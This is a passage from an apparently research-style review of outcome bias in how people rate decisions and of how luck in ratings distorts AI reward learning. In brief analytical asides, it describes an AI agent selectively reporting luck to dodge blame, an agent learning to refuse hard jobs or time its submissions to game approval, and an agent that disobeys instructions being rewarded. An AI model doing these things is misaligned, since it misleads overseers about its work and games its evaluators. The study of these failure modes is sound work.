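The factory story may also have helped, because people already know that one coworker's output is not another's, but they have no experience of allocators. Hart and Matthews left out political parties because the theories they were testing don't mention them. This makes their experiments less like an election and more like rating, where the agent being judged usually belongs to no party.

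### Judging a decision after seeing its result

Participants in both games had only results to go on, so neither game could test for outcome bias.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave students short accounts of decisions and the odds the decision-maker had faced. One account describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died.

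Across seven such pairs of cases, the average difference was 0.70 points. The experiment had only 20 students, and each saw both versions of every case. Many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which explains why students gave the two versions the same rating 46 per cent of the time.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants had to correctly answer questions about the odds, the benefit, the outcome and who had made the decision before they could give their ratings. In half of the cases the patient decided instead of the physician.

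| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These differences are large, given that the decision was identical in every row except for who made it. In standard deviations, they are also larger than the original differences for the same cases (0.53 and 0.21), though figures from the two designs are hard to compare. Raters normally see a task end only one way, so seeing only one version is closer to their situation.

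Ratings also varied more after a death than after a success, evidently because some people held the death against the decision-maker much more than others did. The experiment had no group that rated the decision without learning the outcome, so we can't tell whether a success raised ratings, a death lowered them, or both.

This replication covers one medical case. It is the only replication of the 1988 experiments listed in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications. The evidence for outcome bias in general also comes from the other experiments below, which used different decisions and measures.

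### Whether people think results should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes, including four who believed the outcome had not affected them. This suggests that these seven did not take "a good decision" to mean one that turned out well.

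Online participants in the replication saw the matter very differently. Only 44 of them said that the outcome should not count, and the average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1, for definitely not, to 5, for definitely yes. Since they answered after rating the decision, some may have been justifying what they had just done. But even the 44 who rejected the use of outcomes gave an average of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations. (With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1.)

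Most raters may not regard outcome bias as a mistake, so a developer would need to tell them clearly what the score is for. The rest already agree with the instructions but may follow them only in part. Written reasons might not reveal the bias either, because only about one in six participants mentioned the outcome in theirs.

The conference abstract *Do Supervisors Reward Observable Luck?* reports another reason for rewarding luck. Supervisors in that experiment rewarded luck they could plainly see because they considered it fair. They also punished bad luck more than they rewarded good luck. The researcher had expected the reverse, and the result doesn't fit the allocator experiment, where only a win clearly mattered. If raters think an agent whose shipment arrived deserves a better score, showing them the odds will not change their minds.

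### The option not taken

People also judge a decision by what would have happened otherwise. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one example, a man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. Students rated taking the riskier option about 10 points higher on average when it won than when it lost, and they rated turning it down 5 points higher when it would have lost than when it would have won.

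This complicates the advice to show raters how other agents did. If a rater learns that the usual port stayed open while the agent's chosen port closed, the comparison adds a second outcome that nobody could have foreseen. It would be safer to show the average result of many shipments through each port than one shipment that happened to arrive.

The economist Moritz Loewenfeld points to a worse possibility. In Loewenfeld's model, outcome bias can lead people to reward the option they would least want the agent to choose, provided that it usually does better than the alternative. For example, option A might score the number rolled on a die, while option B scores half a point more, except on a six, when it scores only half a point. B beats A on five of the six possible rolls, but A averages 3.5 points and B only 3. Someone who compares the two scores after each roll and rewards the better option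 will usually reward B.

The example matters for ratings based on choices between two results, because such choices record which result was better but not by how much. The rater would have to compare average payoffs, because B would keep winning five times in six however often the comparison was repeated.

### Trust and disobedience

Outcome bias also affects how competent people expect a decision-maker to be in future. Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to rate the quality of physicians' decisions and predict each physician's future competence. They told the students that somebody else had performed the operation and that the physician had known nothing more than the students did. Good outcomes still raised predicted competence by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, even though the analysis left out students who thought outcomes should count. A few students defended using outcomes by saying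 that some physicians are consistently lucky.

Another experiment set luck against good judgement. Each student imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win them $20 each. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, but nobody knew the mix in the mystery deck. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense only after a black card, which is a sign that the mystery deck has few red ones.

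The classmate who lost had therefore chosen better than the one who won. But of the 29 students who read about the loser, 12 became less willing to let that classmate choose for them again and only 3 became more willing. Of the 29 who read about the winner, 13 became more willing and 1 became less willing.

*Good decision vs. good results* found that people also judged an agent by results when they knew exactly how the agent had invested for them. In one setting, they had told the agent how much to invest, and they were more satisfied with an agent who ignored the request and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost money. If people rate AI agents the same way, they will score an agent that disobeys instructions and happens to succeed higher than one that obeys and happens to fail. None of these experiments had participants rate an AI system, so this is still a prediction.

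### Remembering the past as more predictable than it was

Baron and Hershey gave people the odds to exclude hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that it was foreseeable. A judge with hindsight bias gets the odds wrong, whereas a judge with outcome bias may know the odds and still mark down a good bet that lost. Raters can have both biases. For example, a rater who knows that a storm closed the port may remember the forecast as more alarming than it was and also resent the late delivery.

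*Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (Herz, Kistler and colleagues, 2022) uses the early Covid-19 pandemic as a natural test of hindsight bias. On 15 March 2020, the researchers asked people in the United States which restrictions the government should impose. In mid-April, at the peak of the first wave, they asked the same people to recall their March answers and to say what they now thought the government should have done. The study covers the 805 people who answered both surveys.

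On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is strictest, respondents had actually wanted restrictions of about 0.61. In April they thought 0.76 would have been right and remembered having wanted 0.70. Their memories had moved about 60 per cent of the way towards their new opinion, even though they could earn 25 cents for each answer they recalled correctly.

Herz and colleagues then tested whether hindsight bias made people harsher judges. They asked a randomly chosen half of the respondents for their new opinion before asking them to recall the old one, and asked the other half in the opposite order. Giving the new opinion first increased hindsight bias by 36 per cent. Trust in the federal government fell by 0.14 standard deviations more in that group.

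The order of the questions changed hindsight bias by about 0.22 standard deviations and trust by 0.14, so an increase of one standard deviation in hindsight bias would reduce trust by about 0.63 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that the order affected trust only through hindsight bias. Herz and colleagues discuss several other ways the order could have affected trust, such as a wish to appear consistent, and show that none fits all of their results.

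Even if the assumption holds, the estimate is very imprecise. The data are compatible with almost no effect and with one three times as large as the estimate. The difference in trust between the two groups is statistically significant in one standard test (p = 0.047) but not another (p = 0.099). Herz and colleagues also had no time to register their analysis in advance. The evidence that people misremembered their views is strong, but the evidence that this lowered their trust is only suggestive.

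Developers can control the order of questions at no cost. Raters should say what the agent could have known before they say what it should have done. A written note made before the result comes in would be better still, because the rater wouldn't need to remember anything.

### Attempts to remove the bias

In an experiment by Brownback and Kuhn (2019), reported in *Understanding outcome bias*, one participant, the agent, chose how much effort to make for another, the principal. Luck biased the principal's judgement of the agent even though the principal could see exactly how much effort the agent had made. This weakened the agent's reason to try, since effort no longer protected the agent from blame.

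Brownback and Kuhn first let principals choose whether to learn about luck. Principals did not avoid the information, even though it biased them. When agents controlled the information instead, they used it to reduce their own punishment. An AI agent that reports on its own work has the same opportunity, because it can mention bad luck after a failure and leave out good luck after a success. Raters are unlikely to choose not to see the result, so a developer who wants them to judge without it will have to withhold it.

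The other remedy, having independent third parties judge the agents, also failed. If principals had punished unlucky agents only out of anger at losing money, outsiders with nothing at stake should have been fairer. Most raters of AI agents are also outsiders. They don't own the late goods, but this evidence suggests they may still blame the agent for the delay.

Drawing attention to the decision-maker's reasons has worked better. According to Aiyer and colleagues, Sezer and others found in 2016 that outcome bias shrank when people had to consider the decision-makers' intentions before evaluating them, especially when several people had made the decision together. For a shipping agent, this would mean asking the rater to write down why the agent chose the second port before scoring it. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend reviewing a failed decision from the point of view of the person who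 made it.

Experience may also reduce outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues cite research suggesting that the bias is weaker among more senior people in medicine, although stressing their professional identity seems to make it stronger. Experience doesn't remove the bias, though, since the basketball coaches still changed their strategy after narrow losses.

Baron and Hershey's first experiment suggests another method, which they did not test as a remedy. Students who saw the same decision once with a good outcome and once with a bad one often gave it the same rating because they remembered their first answer. A developer could use a simulator to produce such pairs and mix them into a rater's work. Raters who noticed a pair might become more consistent, and the difference between the two scores would measure the outcome bias of those who didn't.

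How an experimenter describes luck may matter too. In 2025 Brownback registered a follow-up, *Outcome bias*, in which the agent can never guarantee the result, and some events decide it regardless of the agent's effort. The experiment presents those events to participants in two ways and measures whether the presentation changes how hard agents work and how much principals punish them.

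## Experiments in which people rate AI agents

Far fewer experiments have asked people to judge an AI system than to judge another person, and researchers designed most of the AI experiments to study trust or blame in general. Only some can separate an AI's luck from its decisions.

Ismagilova and Ploner (2025), in *Ain't blaming you*, ran an experiment that falls between judging people and judging AI, because participants judged a person who could use an algorithm. A principal entrusted a risky financial decision to a human agent, who could make it alone or use the algorithm. The principal then rewarded or penalised the agent, and the researchers varied what the principal knew about the outcome when doing so. Outcomes heavily influenced the evaluation whether the agent or the algorithm had made the decision, so using an algorithm didn't prevent outcome bias.

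### A robot that gave everyone the same advice

Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people rated an AI directly. Participants searched a series of possibly dangerous buildings in an online game. A simulated robot entered each building first and recommended whether to put on protective gear. A player who entered a dangerous building without gear died in the game. The gear always worked, but players had an incentive to finish quickly.

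The researchers scripted the robot's sensor readings, so everyone with the same version of the robot received the same sequence of right and wrong advice. Players with the same version got different results only because they followed or ignored different pieces of advice. The robot had no control over that, so a player who credited it for a good result was rewarding luck.

Afterwards, players rated the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 7. Benevolence included, for example, whether it looked out for what was important to them, and integrity included whether sound principles seemed to guide it. In study 1, 199 people completed three missions of eight buildings each, with a robot that was right either always or about 80 per cent of the time. In study 2, 159 people completed one mission of 45 buildings with a robot that made mistakes and learned from them.

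The table shows how a player's share of correct choices predicted each rating. Each figure is the estimated difference in rating between a player who got every choice right and one who got none right, if both had the same version of the robot and followed its advice equally often. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Trait | Study 1 | Study 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benevolence | 3.02 (1.26) | 4.52 (1.64) |
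| Integrity | 1.91 (0.89) | −0.71 (1.61) |
| Ability | 0.12 (1.45) | 3.03 (1.38) |

Real players differed much less than this. Each additional correct choice was associated with a benevolence rating about 0.13 points higher in study 1 and 0.10 points higher in study 2. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be from 0.02 to 0.23 in study 1 and from 0.03 to 0.17 in study 2.

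Only the benevolence result appeared in both studies. More successful players rated the robot's integrity higher in study 1 but not in study 2, and the integrity scale had just three questions. In study 1, only 78 people answered all the questions about ability, too few for a useful test. In study 2, better results went with higher ability ratings, but adding the players' choices to the analysis didn't clearly improve its predictions (p = 0.079).

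This pattern would be strange if players were using their results to work out how good the robot was, because they should have changed their minds about its ability before its kindness. Gurney and colleagues suggest that players' moods may have affected their ratings, or that players found it more comfortable to blame the robot than themselves. We can't use the data to distinguish these explanations because nobody measured mood.

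Treating the players' results as pure luck is also a problem, because among players who follow the same robot equally often, those with worse results have always followed more of its mistakes. Suppose the robot is right about 19 of 24 buildings and wrongly calls the other five safe, and two players each follow its advice 18 times. One follows 17 correct recommendations and one mistaken one, and so makes 21 correct choices and dies once from bad advice. The other follows 15 correct recommendations and three mistaken ones, and so makes 17 correct choices and dies three times from bad advice.

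Gurney and colleagues accept that harm from bad advice is relevant to a rating, so some of the lower ratings may reflect harm from the robot's real mistakes. Players still rated identical advice differently depending on how it turned out for them, but a cleaner test would use a robot whose advice was sound and sometimes failed by chance.

The analysis is also correlational. For example, attentive players may both choose better and rate more generously. The original experimenters included the ratings as routine, not to test this hypothesis. Gurney and colleagues propose an experiment that would give all players similar results and change only their mood. Players in that experiment would still suffer the consequences themselves, which paid raters usually don't.

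### Two advisers and a delayed result

When several agents work together, a rater also has to decide which of them to blame. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval game in which each player commanded five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's aircraft carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, then saw a final score. The analysis covers 26 people, who each played six games.

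Scores depended mainly on when players sent out their defenders. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. The timing of attacks mattered less. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they left their defence unchanged. They changed much less after a good game (p = 0.002). Since the attack adviser recommended attacking early, Parakh and Feigh conclude that players were blaming the wrong adviser.

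Players may not have been blaming the attack adviser. Both tasks used the same five aircraft, so a player who had just lost might delay an attack to keep some aircraft for defence. After every game, players rated their trust in each adviser and reported whether either had given completely wrong advice. Parakh and Feigh did not analyse these answers, which would be more direct evidence of blame than a change of tactics.

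The sample is also very small for the conclusions drawn from it. Each player played six games and so had only five chances to change strategy, or 130 across all players, and the same player's changes are not independent of one another. Parakh and Feigh then divided these changes by previous strategy and result, which left few in each group. They also found that players became more cautious after losing, but this was statistically significant only for extreme scores (p = 0.043), not for moderate ones (p = 0.135).

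They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, without proving it was optimal. The study makes it plausible that people correct the wrong thing after a delayed failure, but it can't show how often a rater would blame the wrong agent. A developer who needs separate scores for two agents could avoid the problem by replacing one agent at a time in a simulator and comparing the results.

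### Whether people judge AI more harshly than people

The evidence on whether people blame AI more or less than they blame each other is too mixed for developers to know how to adjust the findings from experiments on human decision-makers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both had made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. In a third, a human, a group and an AI-driven robot received similar amounts of blame.

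Whether an outcome is good or bad may affect how people divide responsibility for it between a human and an AI. According to research that Parakh and Feigh cite, people tend to see a good outcome as the joint work of both but hold only one responsible for a bad outcome, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI.

People may also overestimate what an AI could have known. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged a case in which an AI system and its user had both contributed to a bad outcome. They blamed the AI more than the user and thought the AI was much better able to foresee the outcome, with average foreseeability ratings of 68 for the AI and 38 for the user.

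The AI in that case may have been better able to foresee the outcome. But if raters generally assume that AI agents can foresee outcomes, they will treat bad luck as negligence. A rater who thinks the shipping agent must have known about the storm will mark it down for choosing the second port, even if no forecast had mentioned a storm. Developers could reduce this error by showing raters the information the agent had when it chose.

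An experiment has to include both good and bad outcomes to measure how much the outcome matters. All 50 participants judged a bad one. *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* (Stachowicz and Idzikowska, 2026) likewise asked 212 people whether they would use an AI or human adviser again after a negative outcome. That design can compare the two advisers, but it can't show how much better people would have thought of either after a success.

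In a preregistered experiment, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025, *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*) showed 900 people sequences of successful and unsuccessful predictions. The researchers attributed identical sequences to an AI model, a human forecaster or a random device. A better record raised participants' expectations most when they thought the forecaster was human. Experiments on human decision-makers may therefore overstate how much a lucky streak improves people's opinion of an AI.

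Failures may affect ratings differently. Experiments in the mid-2010s found "algorithm aversion": people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided using it even when it forecast better than a person. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* reports that the effect depends heavily on the task and weakens when people have some control over the algorithm or see that it can learn. In other settings, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Most of this research measures whether people take advice, not how they would score it. Someone might stop using a forecasting tool after one bad miss and still rate the forecast as reasonable.

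### What a choice between two runs expresses

Developers often ask raters which of two runs they prefer, and then have to assume something about why. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two possible assumptions. The usual one is that people prefer the run with the higher partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collected in the part of the run the rater saw:

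partial return = reward at step 1 + reward at step 2 + … + reward at the last step

The alternative is that people prefer the run with the lower regret, which measures how far each of the agent's choices fell short of the best one available:

regret = sum over all steps of (value of the best available action − value of the action taken)

The value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it if it makes the best possible choices from then on. This value is an average over everything that might happen, so regret doesn't depend on how chance events turned out.

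Both models then use the Bradley–Terry formula to predict how often a rater will prefer one run to another. The partial return model scores a run by its partial return, and the regret model scores it by the negative of its regret.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000. The average prize is $1, so buying a ticket loses $1 on average.

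| Run | Partial return | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buys a ticket and wins | 998 | 1 |
| Buys a ticket and loses | −2 | 1 |
| Doesn't buy a ticket | 0 | 0 |

A rater who follows partial return will prefer buying the winning ticket to not buying, while one who follows regret will prefer not buying, whether or not the ticket won. Likewise, sending goods through the better port has a regret of zero even if a storm then closes it, while sending them through the worse port has a regret of 0.2 even if they arrive. Outcome bias makes a rater's choices fit the partial return model better and the regret model worse.

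The difference also affects what a developer can learn from the choices. Knox and colleagues prove this with an agent that chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10. The agent should take the gamble if the prize is 11, which makes it worth 0.5 on average, and refuse it if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5.

A rater who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last for either prize. Even an unlimited number of such choices would not reveal whether the gamble was worth taking. A rater who follows regret would prefer the gamble to the safe option when the prize is 11, even after seeing it lose, and would prefer the safe option when the prize is 9. (If raters follow partial return but sometimes make mistakes, how often they do so can provide some of the missing information,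 because they should make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.)

To find out which model describes real people better, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50. Most moves lose a point or two, and the grid also has coins to collect and roadblocks to avoid. After learning the rules, participants chose between two short paths at a time. The final data contain 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

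The regret model predicted these choices better than the partial return model, though neither predicted individual choices at all accurately. The regret model's average error, measured by cross-entropy loss, was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave about a 57 per cent chance to the option the person chose, compared with 54 per cent for the partial return model and 50 per cent for guessing.

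Nothing in the game happened by chance, so this result is not evidence about luck. The regret model did better because it takes account of where the van ends up. Knox and colleagues compare a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the impact, with a clip of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first has the higher partial return, but most people would prefer the second.

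When nothing happens by chance, regret simplifies to

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward collected + best total still possible from the end)

If two runs start in the same place and the rater sees both through to the end, after which nothing more is possible, the two models make identical predictions unless chance is involved. The human data did not include chance. A rater who sees whether each of two shipments arrived is judging complete runs like these. Knox and colleagues suspected that people could express either kind of preference, depending on how they were trained and how the developer asked.

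### Changing what raters express

Raters' answers depend on the circumstances in which they give them. For example, people who believe an AI will learn from their answers sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm, according to research cited in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own experiments used the delivery game to test three ways of steering raters towards partial return or regret.

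The table compares a control group with raters whom the researchers tried to steer. Each pair of figures is the percentage of each group's choices that the intended model predicted correctly, with the control group first.

| Method | Raters in each group | Steering towards partial return | Steering towards regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the relevant figure for each path | 39–43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
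| Training raters in the same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training raters, then changing the game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Showing raters the figures had a large effect in both directions, although nobody told them to use the figures. Calculating regret requires the correct reward for every step, and a developer who knew those rewards would not need raters. In a task like shipping, a developer may still be able to show part of the calculation, such as each port's chance of on-time arrival given what the agent knew.

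Raters learned to calculate one of two quantities, partial return or regret, and practised applying it to pairs, with feedback. The training worked in the game they had trained on, but it roughly doubled the time the study took. When the game changed, raters trained on partial return still followed it, while training on regret had no measurable effect. Raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate and thought they were worse at the calculation, but they agreed with their rule more, giving it an average of 6.6 out of 7 compared with the other group's 4.8.

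Changing the question is easy, but only one of the two new wordings had the intended effect. Raters followed partial return more often when asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not make them follow regret more often. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement. Even so, these findings suggest that it is easier to draw raters' attention to results than to decisions.

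None of these four tests involved chance either. In a follow-up, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels that moved the van to another tunnel at random. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the van was far from its destination and a bad one when it was close. Regret judges only the decision to enter. The researchers compared it with a model called change in expected return, which also counts where the van happened to come out:

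change in expected return = reward collected + best average total from the end − best average total from the start

With the neutral question, change in expected return predicted 67.8 per cent of choices and regret predicted 65.9 per cent. Ten raters judged 50 pairs each, so the gap is about nine choices in 500 and could easily be chance. The two models probably predict the same choice for most pairs, so overall accuracy is a weak test. A better test would count only the pairs in which the worse decision had the luckier result.

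Asking about decision-making did not help this time either. Regret predicted 61.2 per cent of choices in that group, slightly fewer than in the control group, although this difference could also be due to chance. A third question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make raters pay more attention to where the van ended up. By one measure, it moved their choices towards regret instead. So there is currently no good evidence that a developer can remove the effect of luck by asking raters to judge the decision.

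The researchers' method of excluding inattentive raters may also have affected the tunnel results. They dropped anyone who ever preferred a path that ended by hitting a sheep to one that didn't. This is sensible when nothing happens by chance, because hitting a sheep is then always a mistake. But when chance can turn a good decision into a bad result, the rule could exclude the raters who judge decisions most fairly. Exclusions were common in these experiments. For example, the researchers removed 33 of the 60 participants in the earlier test of question wording.

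### Allowing for raters' mistakes

Instead of changing the raters, a developer can measure how reliable they are and adjust for it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, do this by adding a number, β, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (reward of B − reward of A)))

The larger β is, the more reliably the rater picks the better option. When β is zero, the rater chooses at random. To estimate β, the developer first gives people a task in which the correct rewards are known and measures how often they pick the better option.

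In simulations, overestimating raters' reliability did much more damage than underestimating it. A learning system that overestimates reliability treats raters' mistakes as strong evidence about what they want. Using an estimate of reliability, β, also helped when simulated raters had systematic biases and when real people gave the feedback.

How well this would work for errors caused by luck depends on the task. Raters who prefer whichever shipment arrived on time will favour the better of the two ports in about four out of five pairs that don't tie. Calibration would correctly show that these raters are useful but fallible, and the developer could make up for their mistakes by collecting more comparisons.

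But luck can also make the worse option win most of the time, as in Loewenfeld's dice example. No positive β then fits raters who compare results, because a positive β means that raters pick the better option more often than not. The best the developer can do is set β to zero, which means ignoring the raters' choices.

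## What luck in the ratings does to the agent being trained

A rater who blames an agent for a storm gives it the wrong score, but one wrong score barely changes the agent. Training combines thousands of scores, so errors caused by luck can cancel out, but only under certain conditions. Some common training methods violate those conditions even when every rater reports results accurately.

### When luck cancels out

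The policy gradient method, a basic form of reinforcement learning, makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's score was positive and less likely if the score was negative. A larger score produces a larger adjustment.

Let π(*a*) be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in a given situation, and let ∇ stand for the gradient, which describes how a quantity changes as the program adjusts the model. Each attempt then changes the model in proportion to the score times ∇log π(*a*). If luck adds the same amount *b* to the score on average, whichever action the agent takes, its average effect on the model is

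average effect of luck = Σ π(*a*) × *b* × ∇log π(*a*)

= *b* × Σ ∇π(*a*) = *b* × ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all available actions. The second line follows because π(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*) equals ∇π(*a*), and because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

In the shipping example, luck averages zero at both ports. A rater who always blames the agent for storms and credits it for calm weather therefore still trains it, on average, to choose the better port. The rater's bad moods do no lasting harm either, as long as they don't depend on what the agent did.

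The cost is that the developer needs more attempts. To tell two options apart, a developer needs about

attempts per option = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × luck variance / gap²

The gap is the true difference between the options' average scores. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80 per cent chance of finding one that does. If the gap is 0.1 and luck has a standard deviation of 1, the developer needs about 1,570 attempts at each option. With the same gap and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 390 are enough. The two ports differ by 0.2 and luck varies less there, so about 60 shipments through each would be enough.

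A training run doesn't carry out this test, but noise slows training in the same way. An agent can also settle on the wrong option too early. If it stops using the second port after one storm, it never collects the successes that would have corrected the mistake.

A reward model can average out some of the luck in advance. Suppose developers train it on scores that reflect results, but give it only the agent's decision and the information the agent had. At best, it will predict the average score for such a decision, which leaves out the luck. If the training data also includes how the shipment ended, the model will learn to reward lucky endings as the raters did.

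### When luck changes what the agent learns

Luck no longer averages out when the agent can choose its conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of summer shipments and 75 per cent of winter shipments arrive on time, whatever the agent does. The agent will score 20 points higher in summer, so if it can turn down jobs, training will teach it to refuse winter work. Comparing each shipment only with others from the same season removes the incentive to refuse winter work. Some voters make a similar adjustment when they compare their country's growth with that of other countries.

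Choosing the timing can have a similar effect. Imagine an agent that trades cargo space and gains or loses $1 each day with equal probability. A rater approves its work if it is ahead when it submits its accounts. If it has to submit them on the tenth day, it will be ahead 38 per cent of the time. If it can submit them as soon as it is ahead, or on the tenth day if it never is, its work will be approved 75 per cent of the time, even though its average profit is still zero.

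The trading rater is easy to fool because approval does not depend on the size of the profit or loss. If scores rise in a straight line with the result, the option with the better average result always gets the higher average score. With any other kind of score, the worse option can score higher on average. Suppose a safe action always yields 60, while a risky one yields 100 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise, an average of 44.

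| How the rater scores | Safe action | Risky action | Action that training favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the result itself as the score | 60 on average | 44 on average | Safe |
| Approves results above 50 | Approved 100% of the time | Approved 30% of the time | Safe |
| Approves results above 80 | Never approved | Approved 30% of the time | Risky |
| Prefers the better of two results, one from each action | Preferred 70% of the time | Preferred 30% of the time | Safe |

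A rater who approves only results above 80 trains the agent to take the risky action, although it is worse on average. More data doesn't help, because the risky action really does get approved 30 per cent of the time and the safe action never does.

A low standard can cause the opposite mistake. If the risky action yielded 100 with probability 0.6, its average would be 68, better than the safe action's 60. A rater who approves anything above 50 would still approve the safe action more often. Choosing between two results isn't a general solution either, since it gives the right answer here but the wrong one in Loewenfeld's dice example.

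### Imitating the winners

Some developers skip the scores and train the agent to imitate its successful attempts. In the example, if success means a result above 80, every attempt they keep is a risky one.

Keeping the best of several attempts can have the same effect without any fixed standard, because the choice depends more on luck as the number of attempts grows. Suppose the agent takes each action half the time. If the developer draws two attempts and keeps the better one, the risky action makes up 40 per cent of the attempts kept, so imitating them improves the agent. With eight attempts, at least one risky action will probably have paid off, and the risky share rises to 73 per cent.

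*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies a more flexible form of imitation. A model learns to predict which action came before a given result, and the developer then asks it for a good result. In the paper's simplest test, one action always earned 1. A second earned 1 half the time but had an average loss of 2.5, and a third was a gamble that also lost on average. The records contained all three actions equally often.

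When the developer asks this model for a result of 1, it imitates the recorded attempts that got 1. Two thirds of those used the safe action, and one third used a gamble that happened to succeed. The model therefore gambles a third of the time and gets −0.17 on average, however many records it was trained on.

Paster and colleagues proved that asking for a result works reliably only if knowing the result reveals nothing about how chance events turned out. Their own method, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups that carry no such information, then labels each attempt with its group's average result. In a version of the puzzle game 2048, ordinary imitation won 57 per cent of games and ESPER won 81 per cent. Giving ordinary imitation 20 times as much data made no difference. (In Connect Four they give two different scores for ordinary imitation, 0.8 and 0.2, but both are well below ESPER's 0.99.)

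ESPER has to learn how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is hard to predict. The gambling test didn't require ESPER, since a standard method that estimates the average value of each action also earned the maximum from the same records. Those records contained enough information about the gambles, and ordinary imitation went wrong because it ignored the attempts that lost.

### Comparing attempts under the same conditions

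In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a language model attempts the same task several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and reinforces the attempts that scored above average.

Like other forms of benchmarking, this removes luck that affects every attempt equally. In the earlier example, luck had a variance of 4, of which 3 was shared and 1 was private to each attempt. A simulator that gives every attempt in a group the same weather removes the shared part and leaves the private part, which only more attempts can average out. The number of attempts needed to detect a gap of 0.1 falls from about 6,300 per option to about 1,570.

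Shared events can still affect some attempts more than others. If the simulator closes the second port for the whole group, the attempts that used that port fail and the others succeed. The agent then learns from that group to avoid the better port. It learns to prefer that port only over many groups with different weather, so a developer should vary the storms between groups as well as repeat attempts within each one.

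A more thorough approach would subtract the luck itself. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, show how to split a result into three parts:

result = average result + skill + luck

The average result is what the agent would usually achieve from its starting point. Skill is the difference each of its actions made to the expected result, compared with its usual behaviour. Luck is the difference each chance event that followed made to the expected result. If the shipping agent normally uses each port half the time, its average result is 0.8. Choosing the second port adds 0.1 for skill, and the storm subtracts 0.9 for luck, which gives the actual result of 0.

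Training on the skill part alone would teach the agent that it had chosen well. Pan and Schölkopf calculate that part by requiring luck to average zero after every action, which means knowing what else could have happened and how likely it was. They train a second model to estimate this, and test the method on simplified video games. The estimate would be much harder for real shipments, because nobody can replay the week to see how often the port would have closed.

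### Training on real events

Forecasting shows how developers can train a model on noisy results outside games. The model gives the probability of a future event, and developers score the forecast once they know what happened. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

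The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest forecasts get the best average score. On a single outcome, though, a worse forecast can score better. The right forecast for rolling a six is 1 in 6, but whenever a six comes up, a model that was certain of it scores better than one that gave the right forecast.

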